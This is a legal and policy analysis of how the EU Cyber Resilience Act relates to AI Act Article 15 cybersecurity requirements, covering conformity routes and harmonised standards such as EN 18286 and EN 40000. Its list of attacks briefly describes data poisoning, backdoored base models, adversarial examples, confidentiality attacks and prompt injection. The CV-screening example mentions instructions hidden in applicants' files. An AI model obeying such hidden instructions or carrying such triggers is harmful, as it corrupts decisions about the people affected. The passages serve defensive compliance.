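# The Cyber Resilience Act, its harmonised standards and the draft AI cybersecurity standard prEN 18282

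## What the two laws require and what a harmonised standard does

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is a European Union regulation that sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. The AI Act, another EU regulation, sets stricter rules for riskier uses of artificial intelligence, including a cybersecurity requirement for high-risk uses. Many products fall under both laws. For example, the CRA covers an app for ranking job applicants because it is software, and the AI Act generally treats it as high-risk because it is an AI system for recruitment. Under certain conditions, Article 12 of the CRA allows the company selling such an app to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement by meeting the CRA's. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance with each law. One of these, prEN 18282, covers the cybersecurity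 of AI systems (the prefix "prEN" marks a draft and becomes "EN" on adoption).

### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software whose intended or foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. The European Commission's November 2026 notice, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, lists connected door locks, routers, microprocessors, operating systems, browsers and password managers as examples. The Act excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment because other EU laws govern them. Much high-risk AI is in these excluded products.

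A product also includes the remote data processing it needs to work. Under Recital 11 of the CRA, remote software counts as part of the product if the manufacturer, or someone working on its behalf, designed and developed it and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. This includes a cloud service through which an owner controls a smart lock. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that an app's manufacturer built and runs on its own servers to produce the app's answers. A model that another company developed independently and offers as a cloud service does not count, but the manufacturer's risk assessment must still cover the product's dependence on it.

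An AI system that customers reach only through a website, with no app or device that relies on it, is probably not a product with digital elements. For cloud services, Recital 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act refers to Directive (EU) 2022/2555 on network and information security, which generally applies to medium-sized and larger providers.

Most duties fall on the manufacturer, the party that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Importers and distributors mainly have to check that the manufacturer has met its duties. These duties apply only to commercial supply. Under recital 15, supply may be commercial even if the supplier charges no price, for example if it requires users to hand over personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Open-source software that its maker does not monetise is not covered,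 but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product is responsible for the security of the whole product.

### What Annex I asks for

Annex I of the CRA contains the essential cybersecurity requirements. Part I covers the product itself. It sets a general duty to ensure a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks, then lists thirteen more specific properties. For example, a product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, have a secure default configuration, and protect the confidentiality of the data it stores or transmits, such as by encrypting it.

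The manufacturer carries out and documents a cybersecurity risk assessment, which determines which of the thirteen properties apply to its product. If it concludes that a property does not apply, the technical documentation must give a clear justification. Anyone checking a manufacturer's work should therefore start with the risk assessment, because a missing safeguard may be legitimate but is a breach if there is no sound justification for it.

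Part II covers how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. It must draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's components that covers at least the top-level dependencies. It must fix vulnerabilities without delay, usually through free security updates. It must also have a policy for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, so that outside researchers know where to report a flaw and what will happen next. These duties last for the product's support period. The minimum is five years, or the product's expected period of use if that is shorter.

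Neither part contains a requirement specific to AI. Recital 8 describes the requirements as technology-neutral, and an AI product has to meet the same list as a router.

For most products, the manufacturer may carry out the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the law, without an outside body. Stricter procedures apply to products the CRA lists as "important" or "critical". Important products include smart door locks, baby monitors, alarm systems and wearable health devices. After the assessment, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the product's compliance.

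### High-risk AI systems and Article 15

Article 6 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One is to have a sensitive use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Lawyers often call these systems "stand-alone". A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

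The other route runs through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under one of the EU laws in Annex I of the AI Act, or is itself such a product, and if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product. (This Annex I has nothing to do with Annex I of the CRA. The shared number is a regular source of confusion.)

In July 2026 the EU narrowed what counts as a safety component through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that also wrote the link to the CRA into the AI Act. Under its recital 7, an AI system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Systems that serve only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation have no such function, and building an AI system into a regulated product does not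 by itself give it one. Whether a system has a safety function therefore depends largely on the intended purpose that the provider writes down. Under the AI Act, the provider is the party that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. For a product under both laws, the provider and the CRA's manufacturer are often the same company.

Article 15 of the AI Act sets three easily confused requirements for high-risk systems. Accuracy concerns how often the system gets the right result, and the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Robustness concerns unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as those caused by a dirty camera lens or a sensor that drops out. Cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks on the system. A medical image classifier could be well protected against attackers and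 still be wrong a third of the time, so Article 12 of the CRA covers only the cybersecurity requirement. A provider that relies on Article 12 must still prove accuracy and robustness separately.

Article 15(5) sets out the cybersecurity requirement. A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five kinds of problem:

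- Data poisoning is tampering with the training data so that the model learns something false, as when an attacker slips mislabelled images into a data set.
- Model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained component, such as a downloaded base model with a hidden trigger, that the provider then uses in training its own system.
- Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker crafts to make a finished model err, such as a road sign with stickers that cause a car's vision system to misread it. (The Act's other name for this is model evasion.)
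- Confidentiality attacks extract information that should stay secret, such as personal records from the training data or the model's own parameters.
- Model flaws are weaknesses in the model itself that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone planted them.

The Act briefly explains the first three terms but does not define "confidentiality attacks" or "model flaws", so the last two descriptions above follow ordinary usage in the field. The list is also not exhaustive. It does not name prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, but this is plainly an attempt to alter a system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability.

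### How a harmonised standard gains legal effect

Neither law specifies which tests to run or what counts as enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide that detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request to support a particular EU law, and using them is voluntary.

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, in which the European Commission names the legal requirements that the standards should cover. It can send a request to three bodies: CEN, the general European standards committee; CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart; and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. The Commission sent its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and its CRA request to all three in February 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI standards, the AI Act request covers ten areas, including cybersecurity, accuracy and robustness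 as separate items.

Experts from industry, research and civil society then write the draft in a technical committee, which they join through their national standards bodies. The committee for AI is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings to watch for mismatches with the law, but they do not write the text. When a draft is ready, the national bodies put it out for public enquiry, collect comments and vote on it. The committee revises the draft, the national bodies normally hold a final formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result as an EN.

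At this point anyone can buy the standard, but it has no special legal effect. The European Commission still has to review it against the law. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in an inquiry into the AI standards, that if the review is positive, it adopts a decision publishing the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Only this citation creates the presumption of conformity, under which an authority must treat a product that follows the standard as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, until someone shows otherwise. The Commission says that in practice this moves the burden to the authorities to disprove conformity. A company can follow an uncited standard, and this may be good evidence of careful work, but the company must then show for itself that its product meets the legal requirements.

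For some products, citation also determines who assesses them. The manufacturer of an "important" product in the CRA's lower class, such as a browser or password manager, may assess the product itself if it fully applies cited standards that cover the requirements. Without such standards or an equivalent, such as an EU certification scheme, it must have an outside body assess the product.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Each cited AI standard has an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act, so the annex is the first place to check the standard's legal effect. The Commission can also cite a standard with restrictions, which leave particular clauses without legal effect.

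EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard published so far. It specifies a quality management system, the procedures a provider uses to organise its design, testing and monitoring work. The Commission asked for a new text because the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, has goals and definitions that do not match the Act's. The draft (catalogued in CEN's *prEN 18286*, 2026) went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July.

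Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October. Both are secondary accounts, so a provider that needs the exact date for its files should take it from the decision in the Official Journal. On either date, the standard had been on sale for more than two months before it could support any presumption of conformity.

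EN 18286 has a narrower legal reach than its prominence suggests. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the subjects the standard addresses, but EN 18286 governs how a provider runs its organisation, and a provider cannot use it to show that a particular system withstands data poisoning. The European Commission's standardisation request also describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, whereas the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. A provider that wants to use EN 18286 as more than good evidence should check what legal effect the implementing decision gives it.

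### When the rules apply

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | CRA: manufacturers report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 11 December 2027 | CRA: main obligations, including Annex I |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: rules for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products |

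The AI Act dates were originally 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for embedded ones. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved them because, according to its recital 2, late standards and late national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, and that every AI Act standard except EN 18286 was still in development.

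The CRA's reporting duty already applies. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty also covers products that were on the market before the CRA's main obligations begin on 11 December 2027. Those obligations apply to older products only if someone substantially modifies them after that date.

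The AI Act's requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems begin to apply nine days before the CRA's. For embedded high-risk systems, the CRA's requirements apply almost eight months before the AI Act's, so a manufacturer whose embedded system falls under both laws will have to meet the CRA's Annex I requirements before Article 15 of the AI Act applies.

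## Deciding whether Cyber Resilience Act compliance counts for the AI Act

Under Article 12 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies three conditions. A provider first has to establish that both laws cover its system, which is not the case for many high-risk systems.

### Whether both laws cover the system

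Article 12 of the CRA applies only to a product with digital elements that is also a high-risk AI system under Article 6 of the AI Act. The CRA's product categories and the AI Act's high-risk classification are independent. The CRA is not one of the product safety laws listed in the AI Act's Annex I, so an AI feature in a password manager does not become high-risk just because password managers are "important" products under the CRA.

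Medical devices are the clearest example of products for which CRA compliance cannot count towards the AI Act. The CRA excludes them but the AI Act does not, so the provider of high-risk diagnostic software must meet Article 15 of the AI Act directly. The Commission may relax this requirement. Article 2(13) of the AI Act, which the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI added, requires it to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying where equivalent sectoral rules, possibly including those for medical devices, can limit the AI Act's requirements.

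The CRA also excludes cars and marine equipment, but Article 15 of the AI Act generally does not apply to them directly either. They are covered by laws listed in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, and the AI Act mostly leaves such products to sectoral rules. Those rules are to add requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 later.

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to the same list. The CRA does cover machinery, so the maker of an AI safety component for an industrial robot will have to meet the CRA and, by 2 August 2028, new AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. Article 12 of the CRA refers only to the requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, so on its wording it does not extend to the machinery version of them.

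Systems built for in-house use fall outside the CRA for a different reason. The AI Act covers a company that develops a high-risk system and puts it into service for its own use, but the CRA covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A bank that writes its own credit-scoring software and runs it only for its own loan officers therefore has a high-risk AI system but no CRA product, because it does not supply the software to anyone. Recital 16 of the CRA expressly gives the same result for public bodies that develop software exclusively for their own use.

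The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes stand-alone online services, as the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) confirm. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance, software is covered only if the user downloads, installs or otherwise receives it and operates it on their own side. A company that sells the same tool as an installed program and as a browser service may therefore be able to use Article 12 only for the installed program.

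Providers that cannot use Article 12 of the CRA can use EU cybersecurity certification as well as harmonised standards. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate or statement of conformity from an EU cybersecurity certification scheme creates a presumption of conformity with Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, if the Official Journal has published the relevant reference. This route does not depend on the CRA, so providers of medical devices and web services can use it too. The presumption applies only to what the certificate or statement covers. For example, a certificate that covers encryption and access control, but not training data, gives no presumption about data poisoning.

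### The three conditions

Article 12(1) joins its conditions with "and", so the provider must meet all of them:

- (a) The product meets the essential cybersecurity requirements in Part I of Annex I of the CRA.
- (b) The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet those in Part II.
- (c) The EU declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

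Article 12 expressly leaves the accuracy and robustness requirements untouched.

The CRA lets the provider combine much of the paperwork. The cybersecurity risk assessment may form part of the risk assessment that the AI Act requires. One set of technical documentation and one declaration of conformity cover both laws, and the declaration must identify each law it relates to.

Condition (c) is awkward because a declaration of conformity is a short form. Annex V of the CRA requires the product's identity, the manufacturer's name, a statement of conformity, references to any standards used and details of any outside body involved, but it has no dedicated place for test results. The workable approach is to state in the declaration that the product achieves the Article 15 level of protection, name the standards or specifications that support this, and keep the evidence in the technical documentation.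 The statement carries legal risk because breaches of the CRA's rules on declarations carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Whether CRA compliance is enough

Lawyers could read condition (c) in two ways. On the narrow reading, a product that meets Annex I of the CRA has the required level of protection, and the declaration only has to record this. On the demanding reading, the provider must also show that the system withstands attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and adversarial examples.

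The narrow reading has some support. Under the first sentence of Recital 77 of the AI Act, a provider may demonstrate compliance with the Act's cybersecurity requirements "by fulfilling the essential cybersecurity requirements" of the CRA. The declaration of conformity is also short, which suggests that the legislators did not expect it to contain a separate technical case. And if a provider must prove the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act anyway, it is unclear what work Article 12 of the CRA saves.

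However, the wording of Article 12 favours the demanding reading. Condition (c) refers to the level of protection under Article 15 of the AI Act. If meeting Annex I were always enough, condition (c) would add almost nothing to (a) and (b). EU courts generally avoid interpretations that leave part of a provision without effect.

After their opening sentence, the recitals support the same reading. Recital 77 treats the system as compliant only "in so far as" the declaration demonstrates that it meets the AI Act's requirements, and Recital 51 of the CRA has a similar limit. Under both recitals, the CRA risk assessment should for this purpose consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, behaviour or performance, including through data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Recitals do not create obligations, but these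 two explain a condition already in the operative text.

Article 8 of the Commission's 2022 proposal for the CRA already applied the rule only "in so far as" the declaration demonstrated the required level of protection. The final text made this qualification a separate condition. That change may only have been tidying, but the legislators still kept the requirement.

The change may also matter to a provider with incomplete evidence. The 2022 wording suggested that a provider could rely on the rule for whichever of Article 15's cybersecurity requirements its declaration covered, and the recitals can still be read that way. Read literally, the final Article 12(1) applies only if the declaration covers all of them. A provider that has dealt with access control but not data poisoning should treat its CRA file as ordinary evidence for Article 15 and address data poisoning separately.

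On the demanding reading, Article 12 saves the provider from duplicating work. The provider does not need to make a second case for access control, encryption, logging and security updates, and it can add AI attacks to a risk assessment it has to carry out anyway.

The CRA's own requirements reduce the difference between the readings. Article 13 of the CRA requires the manufacturer to analyse risks based on the product's intended purpose, foreseeable use and operating environment, and Annex I requires a level of cybersecurity appropriate to those risks. According to Orrick, the July 2026 guidance does not let manufacturers judge what is appropriate by their own risk tolerance or costs. If the manufacturer of an image classifier ignored adversarial examples, it would have trouble showing compliance even with the CRA alone.

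One of the remaining gaps is that a general software security standard could help with condition (a) without proving anything about AI attacks under condition (c).

A second gap comes from where the CRA draws the boundary of the product. Orrick reports that the guidance excludes a manufacturer's internal systems, such as the pipelines that build and test its software, from remote data processing. A pipeline for training a model, where data poisoning takes place, looks similar, although Orrick's examples do not include one. A model that another company runs as a cloud service is also outside the CRA product, but an attack on it can change the outputs of the high-risk system. A further difference is that Annex I of the CRA does not mention fundamental rights.

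The demanding reading is stronger. No court can have ruled on this in a dispute over a product's compliance, because Article 12 does not apply until 11 December 2027. A provider that adopts the narrow reading avoids some testing but risks finding that it never met Article 15. The provider could get evidence for condition (c) from its own tests or, once it is available, from the AI cybersecurity standard prEN 18282.

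### The copy in the AI Act and the Commission's guidance

Since July 2026 the AI Act has also contained the rule, in Article 42(3), which Article 1(18) of the Digital Omnibus added. High-risk AI systems within the CRA's scope count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if they fulfil "the conditions laid down in Article 12(1)" of the CRA.

Article 42(3) does not change what a provider has to prove, because it refers back to all three conditions without restating or softening them. According to recital 19 of the Digital Omnibus, the purpose was to make the link between the laws more visible, and the interplay between them "should not be affected". The recital also repeats the "in so far as" limit, so it is weak support for the narrow reading.

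In the rest of Article 42, standards and certificates create a presumption of compliance, which an authority can rebut. Article 42(3) instead "deems" the system compliant, so an authority would have to show that the provider missed one of the conditions. This difference matters little on the demanding reading, because condition (c) lets the authority ask whether the system achieves the Article 15 level of protection.

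The Commission has so far offered little help on this. Its announcement of the July 2026 guidance, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, lists scope, substantial modification, support periods, reporting and risk assessment among the topics, but not AI. Orrick reports that the guidance notes the potential overlap with the AI Act and that the Commission may address it in later guidance. Version 1.2 of the FAQs, from January 2026, has entries on how the CRA relates to nine other EU laws, but none on the AI Act. An unofficial guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), records a further FAQ update on 2 July, so a provider should check the current version. Neither the guidance nor the FAQs are binding.

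### Which conformity assessment applies

Under Article 12(2) of the CRA, the AI Act's conformity assessment procedure normally determines who checks the system, including against the CRA's cybersecurity requirements. For most systems with a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, this procedure is internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system. The main exception is biometrics, where the AI Act sometimes requires a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. That body may also check the CRA requirements if the authority has confirmed that it meets the CRA's criteria for notified bodies.

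Article 12(3) prevents a manufacturer from using this rule to avoid outside assessment required by the CRA when its product is also high-risk AI. If the AI Act allows internal control but the CRA requires a stricter procedure for an important or critical product, the CRA's procedure applies to the CRA requirements. The provider still assesses the rest of the AI Act's requirements itself.

For a system that qualifies for internal control under the AI Act, the result depends on its CRA category:

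| CRA category | Who assesses the CRA requirements | Who assesses the other AI Act requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product | Provider | Provider |
| Important, class I, with cited standards fully applied | Provider | Provider |
| Important, class I, without such standards or an equivalent | Notified body | Provider |
| Important, class II, such as a firewall | Notified body or certification scheme | Provider |
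| Critical, such as a smartcard | Certification scheme or notified body | Provider |

As of 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, the Official Journal had not cited any CRA standard, so manufacturers could not yet use standards to self-assess any class I product.

### Example: installed CV-screening software

Suppose a company sells a program that employers install on their own servers to read CVs and rank applicants. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the program because it connects to the employer's network, and the AI Act covers it because recruitment is a high-risk use. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* reports that the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include those that identify and shortlist candidates. The exemption for systems that pose no significant risk is unlikely to apply, because it excludes profiling, and ranking people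 by their personal characteristics is normally profiling.

The program's core function is not on the CRA's lists of important and critical products, so the provider can itself assess compliance with both the CRA and the AI Act requirements.

The provider's CRA risk assessment should cover the usual software risks and the ways someone might attack the ranking of applicants. An applicant could hide instructions in a CV. An attacker could tamper with the past hiring decisions in the training data, or extract applicants' personal details from the model. Fundamental rights are relevant because an attack that lowers the ranking of applicants from one ethnic group causes discrimination, even if no data leaks and the program keeps running. The provider should test its defences and refer to the results in the documentation supporting its declaration.

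If the program sends CVs to another company's model, the provider will need evidence from that company. Article 25(4) of the AI Act, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, generally requires the two companies to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The provider should settle these terms before signing the supply contract, since condition (c) is hard to meet without knowing how the supplier protects the model.

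The AI Act's market surveillance authority also supervises such a product under the CRA. It is unclear who does so if the company, or another in its group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. In that case, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act for the system, but the CRA assigns supervision to the authorities "designated" for the AI Act, which may or may not include the AI Office.

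### Example: a network management system

A harder case is software that runs the network of a large data centre and includes an AI module that detects overheating equipment and shuts it down before it catches fire. Annex III of the AI Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The module is meant to prevent a risk to people and property, so it fits the new definition of a safety component if the data centre counts as critical digital infrastructure.

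Small changes to the module would alter this result. An AI module that only balances traffic to improve performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A component intended solely for cybersecurity, such as an intrusion detection tool, is also not a safety component under recital 55 of the AI Act. A provider should settle this classification first, since Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies only if the system is high-risk.

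Network management systems are class I important products under the CRA. If one is also a high-risk AI system for critical infrastructure, the AI Act allows internal control, so Article 12(3) of the CRA applies. Unless the manufacturer applies cited harmonised standards or an equivalent, a notified body must assess the product against the CRA requirements. The manufacturer assesses accuracy, human oversight and the other AI Act requirements itself.

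It is less clear who checks condition (c). Article 12(3) gives the notified body only the CRA's essential requirements to check, while the level of protection in condition (c) comes from the AI Act. The manufacturer should cover attacks on the AI module, such as false temperature readings that trigger a shutdown, in the risk assessment that the notified body receives, so that the body can at least see how the manufacturer has dealt with them.

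How the manufacturer sells the module can matter too. Orrick reports that, under the July 2026 guidance, modules with separate functions are stand-alone products if customers can buy or license them separately. A stand-alone overheating detector might not have network management as its core function, in which case the manufacturer could assess it without a notified body.

### Systems first sold between 2 and 10 December 2027

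The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start to apply nine days before the CRA's main obligations. During those nine days, a provider must meet Article 15 of the AI Act, but Article 12 of the CRA does not yet apply.

Article 42(3) of the AI Act may offer a way around this. It already applies, because the Digital Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 42 is in Section 5. A provider could argue that it has fulfilled the three conditions early. That argument is again weak on condition (c), which requires a declaration issued under the CRA, because the CRA's provisions on declarations do not apply until 11 December either. A provider launching in those nine days should assess its system directly against Article 15.

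According to Orrick, the guidance treats a software version as placed on the market only when the manufacturer first supplies it, not each time someone later downloads it. A version first sold on 5 December 2027 can therefore stay on sale without meeting Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act until someone substantially modifies it. It must still meet Article 15 of the AI Act throughout, and its provider cannot safely rely on Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act.

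| First sale of a stand-alone high-risk system | Article 15 of the AI Act | Annex I of the CRA | Article 12 of the CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2 December 2027 | Applies after a significant design change | Applies after a substantial modification from 11 December | Depends on later changes |
| 2 to 10 December 2027 | Applies | Applies after a substantial modification from 11 December | Not a safe basis at launch |
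| From 11 December 2027 | Applies | Applies | Available |

Systems in the first row that are intended for public authorities must comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2030, even if their design never changes.

The two laws also use different tests for later changes. The AI Act's test is whether the system's design has changed significantly, while the CRA's is whether a change affects compliance with Part I of Annex I or alters the intended purpose. Retraining a CV-screening model in 2028 might meet the first test but not the second, and the provider would then have to meet Article 15 without relying on Article 12. Even where a change meets both tests, Orrick reports that the manufacturer of an older product need not make the whole product comply with the CRA. A provider that wants to use Article 12 should probably do so anyway, because condition (a) applies to the whole product, not only the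 modified part.

A provider planning to launch in early December 2027 could avoid most of these problems by waiting until 11 December. AI systems embedded in regulated products do not have this gap, because the CRA's requirements start before the AI Act's requirements for those systems.

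## Choosing standards for the Cyber Resilience Act requirements

In early December 2026, a manufacturer can buy two finished standards for the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), and there is no sign that either creates a presumption of conformity. The others are still in preparation. European standards bodies are writing separate standards for the products on the CRA's lists of important and critical products, so the standards a manufacturer needs depend on whether its product is listed. Software that ranks job applicants is not listed, so its manufacturer will have to use the general standards.

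### The Commission's request and who writes the standards

In its *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), known as M/606, the European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for standards on 41 items. Items 1 to 15 are horizontal, meaning they apply to all products with digital elements. Item 1 covers the general duty in Part I of the CRA's Annex I, items 2 to 14 cover the thirteen specific properties listed there, and item 15 covers vulnerability handling under Part II. The other 26 items are vertical, meaning each covers one type of important or critical product.

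Working Group 9 (WG 9) of JTC 13, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee for cybersecurity and data protection, is writing the horizontal standards as the EN 40000 series. A work programme from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI (2025) divides the vertical items among other groups. DKE's *CRA-Normungsprojekte* (2026), a June 2026 list from Germany's electrotechnical standards body, gives the current numbers:

| Committee | Products | Standards |
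|---|---|---|
| ETSI TC CYBER | Browsers, password managers, operating systems, routers, firewalls, smart home products, toys, wearables and others | EN 304 617 to 627 and 631 to 636 |
| CENELEC TC 65X (industrial automation) | Industrial firewalls, routers, VPNs, network interfaces, network management and security monitoring systems | EN 50770 series |
| CENELEC TC 47X (semiconductors) | Microprocessors, microcontrollers, other security chips, smartcard platforms | EN 50764 to 50767 |
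| CEN TC 224 (personal identification) | Identity management and biometric readers, secure hardware boxes, smartcard applications | EN 40000-10, EN 40000-11, EN 18330 |
| JTC 13 WG 6 | Smart meter gateways | Not yet numbered |

ETSI is the furthest along with software products. It started the approval process for 17 draft standards in August 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*).

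Six product types have both an ETSI standard and an industrial version from TC 65X, which builds on the IEC 62443 series for industrial automation. The manufacturer of a network management system, for example, will have to decide whether EN 304 621 or the industrial EN 50770-2 fits its product.

A vertical standard may not cover the whole product. IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, a product compliance firm's account of CEN and CENELEC webinars, gives the example of an industrial firewall. The vertical standard would cover its core function, monitoring traffic and blocking unauthorised communication. The manufacturer would assess extras such as dashboards and analytics against IEC 62443-4-2, which the Commission is unlikely to cite in the Official Journal. If the same split applies to network management systems, an AI module that detects overheating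 equipment would probably be an extra. The manufacturer could then apply EN 50770-2 in full and still have no presumption of conformity for the AI module.

### The four parts of EN 40000

| Part | What it serves in Annex I of the CRA | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 40000-1-1, vocabulary | Supports the other parts | Published 18 November 2026 |
| EN 40000-1-2, principles and risk management | Part I, general duty | Published 18 November 2026 |
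| prEN 40000-1-3, vulnerability handling | Part II | Public enquiry closed 5 March 2026; still a draft in mid-November |
| prEN 40000-1-4, generic security requirements | Part I, the thirteen properties | Early draft in March 2026; due 30 October 2027 |

**EN 40000-1-2** sets out how a manufacturer decides what security its product needs. The October 2025 enquiry draft, part of CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), starts with the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use. The manufacturer then sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies assets and threats, estimates the risks, treats them and reviews the result. The draft also covers ten activities across the product's life, from planning to decommissioning. Most steps have assessment criteria and a required output, which someone checking the manufacturer's work can ask to see.

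One example in the draft is a smart door lock. Its foreseeable uses include people sharing access credentials informally and tenants connecting the lock to another company's home automation system. The manufacturer has to consider these uses even if it never intended them. Likewise, a manufacturer of CV-screening software should consider that applicants will send files designed to influence the ranking.

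The draft lets the manufacturer set the criteria for acceptable risk, but those criteria must take account of the state of the art, applicable standards and the product's use. A manufacturer cannot justify a missing safeguard just by recording that it accepts the risk. The draft also contains a sample cybersecurity agreement with suppliers, which a provider could adapt for the company that supplies its AI model. Manufacturers should work from the published text, which may differ from this draft.

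**prEN 40000-1-3** covers how manufacturers handle security flaws in their products. The enquiry draft, from the same CEN and CENELEC series, has six phases: preparation, receipt of reports, verification, remediation, release and post-release. For example, the manufacturer must identify the product's software and hardware components in advance, be able to receive outside reports, and test a fix before releasing it. The draft builds on the international standards ISO/IEC 30111 and ISO/IEC 29147 and turns some of their recommendations into requirements. Riskier products need more frequent testing and may need a more detailed list of components.

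Part 1-3 is the most likely of the four to be useful for a presumption of conformity. In the September 2025 presentation *Horizontal cybersecurity for products with digital elements*, WG 9's convenor described it as the only one of the three main parts that might be suitable for citation (Kokx, 2025). In November 2026 IBF Solutions reported the same expectation and said there were no plans to cite Part 1-2.

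The drafts fit this expectation. CEN and CENELEC normally put the table matching a standard's clauses to the law in an annex called ZA or ZZ. Assessors check this annex before the standard is cited. The draft of Part 1-3 has an Annex ZA, while the draft of Part 1-2 has its table in an ordinary Annex C. Mistakes in ZA and ZZ annexes were among the main reasons standards failed assessment between January 2024 and November 2025, according to a presentation by CEN and CENELEC (2026).

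**prEN 40000-1-4** will be a catalogue of security controls. *Deep Dive Session Security Controls* (D'Amato, 2026), a presentation by the rapporteur for Parts 1-3 and 1-4, explains how it should work. For each of the thirteen properties, the drafters identify threats, set security objectives that address them, and list controls that achieve the objectives. The manufacturer uses its risk assessment to choose the controls and how strong each should be. The assessment criteria apply to the controls, so a tester checks those rather than the broad legal requirement.

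The catalogue builds on EN 18031, a 2024 series of standards for radio equipment. A manufacturer that needs controls now could start with EN 18031, but the drafters are adding to it because the CRA covers more than that series does.

### Deadlines and the gap before December 2027

In July 2026 the Commission proposed giving the standards bodies two more months for most items. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission adopted the amendment on 10 November as Implementing Decision C(2026) 7861, with a total extension of three months. The dates in the last column below are calculated by adding three months to the original deadlines where the extension applies, so a manufacturer should take the exact dates from the decision.

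| Items | Original deadline | July 2026 draft | After adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 15 (EN 40000-1-2 and 1-3) | 30 August 2026 | 30 October 2026 | About 30 November 2026 |
| 16 to 41 (vertical standards) | 30 October 2026 | 31 December 2026 | About 30 January 2027 |
| 2 to 14 (EN 40000-1-4) | 30 October 2027 | 30 October 2027 | 30 October 2027 |

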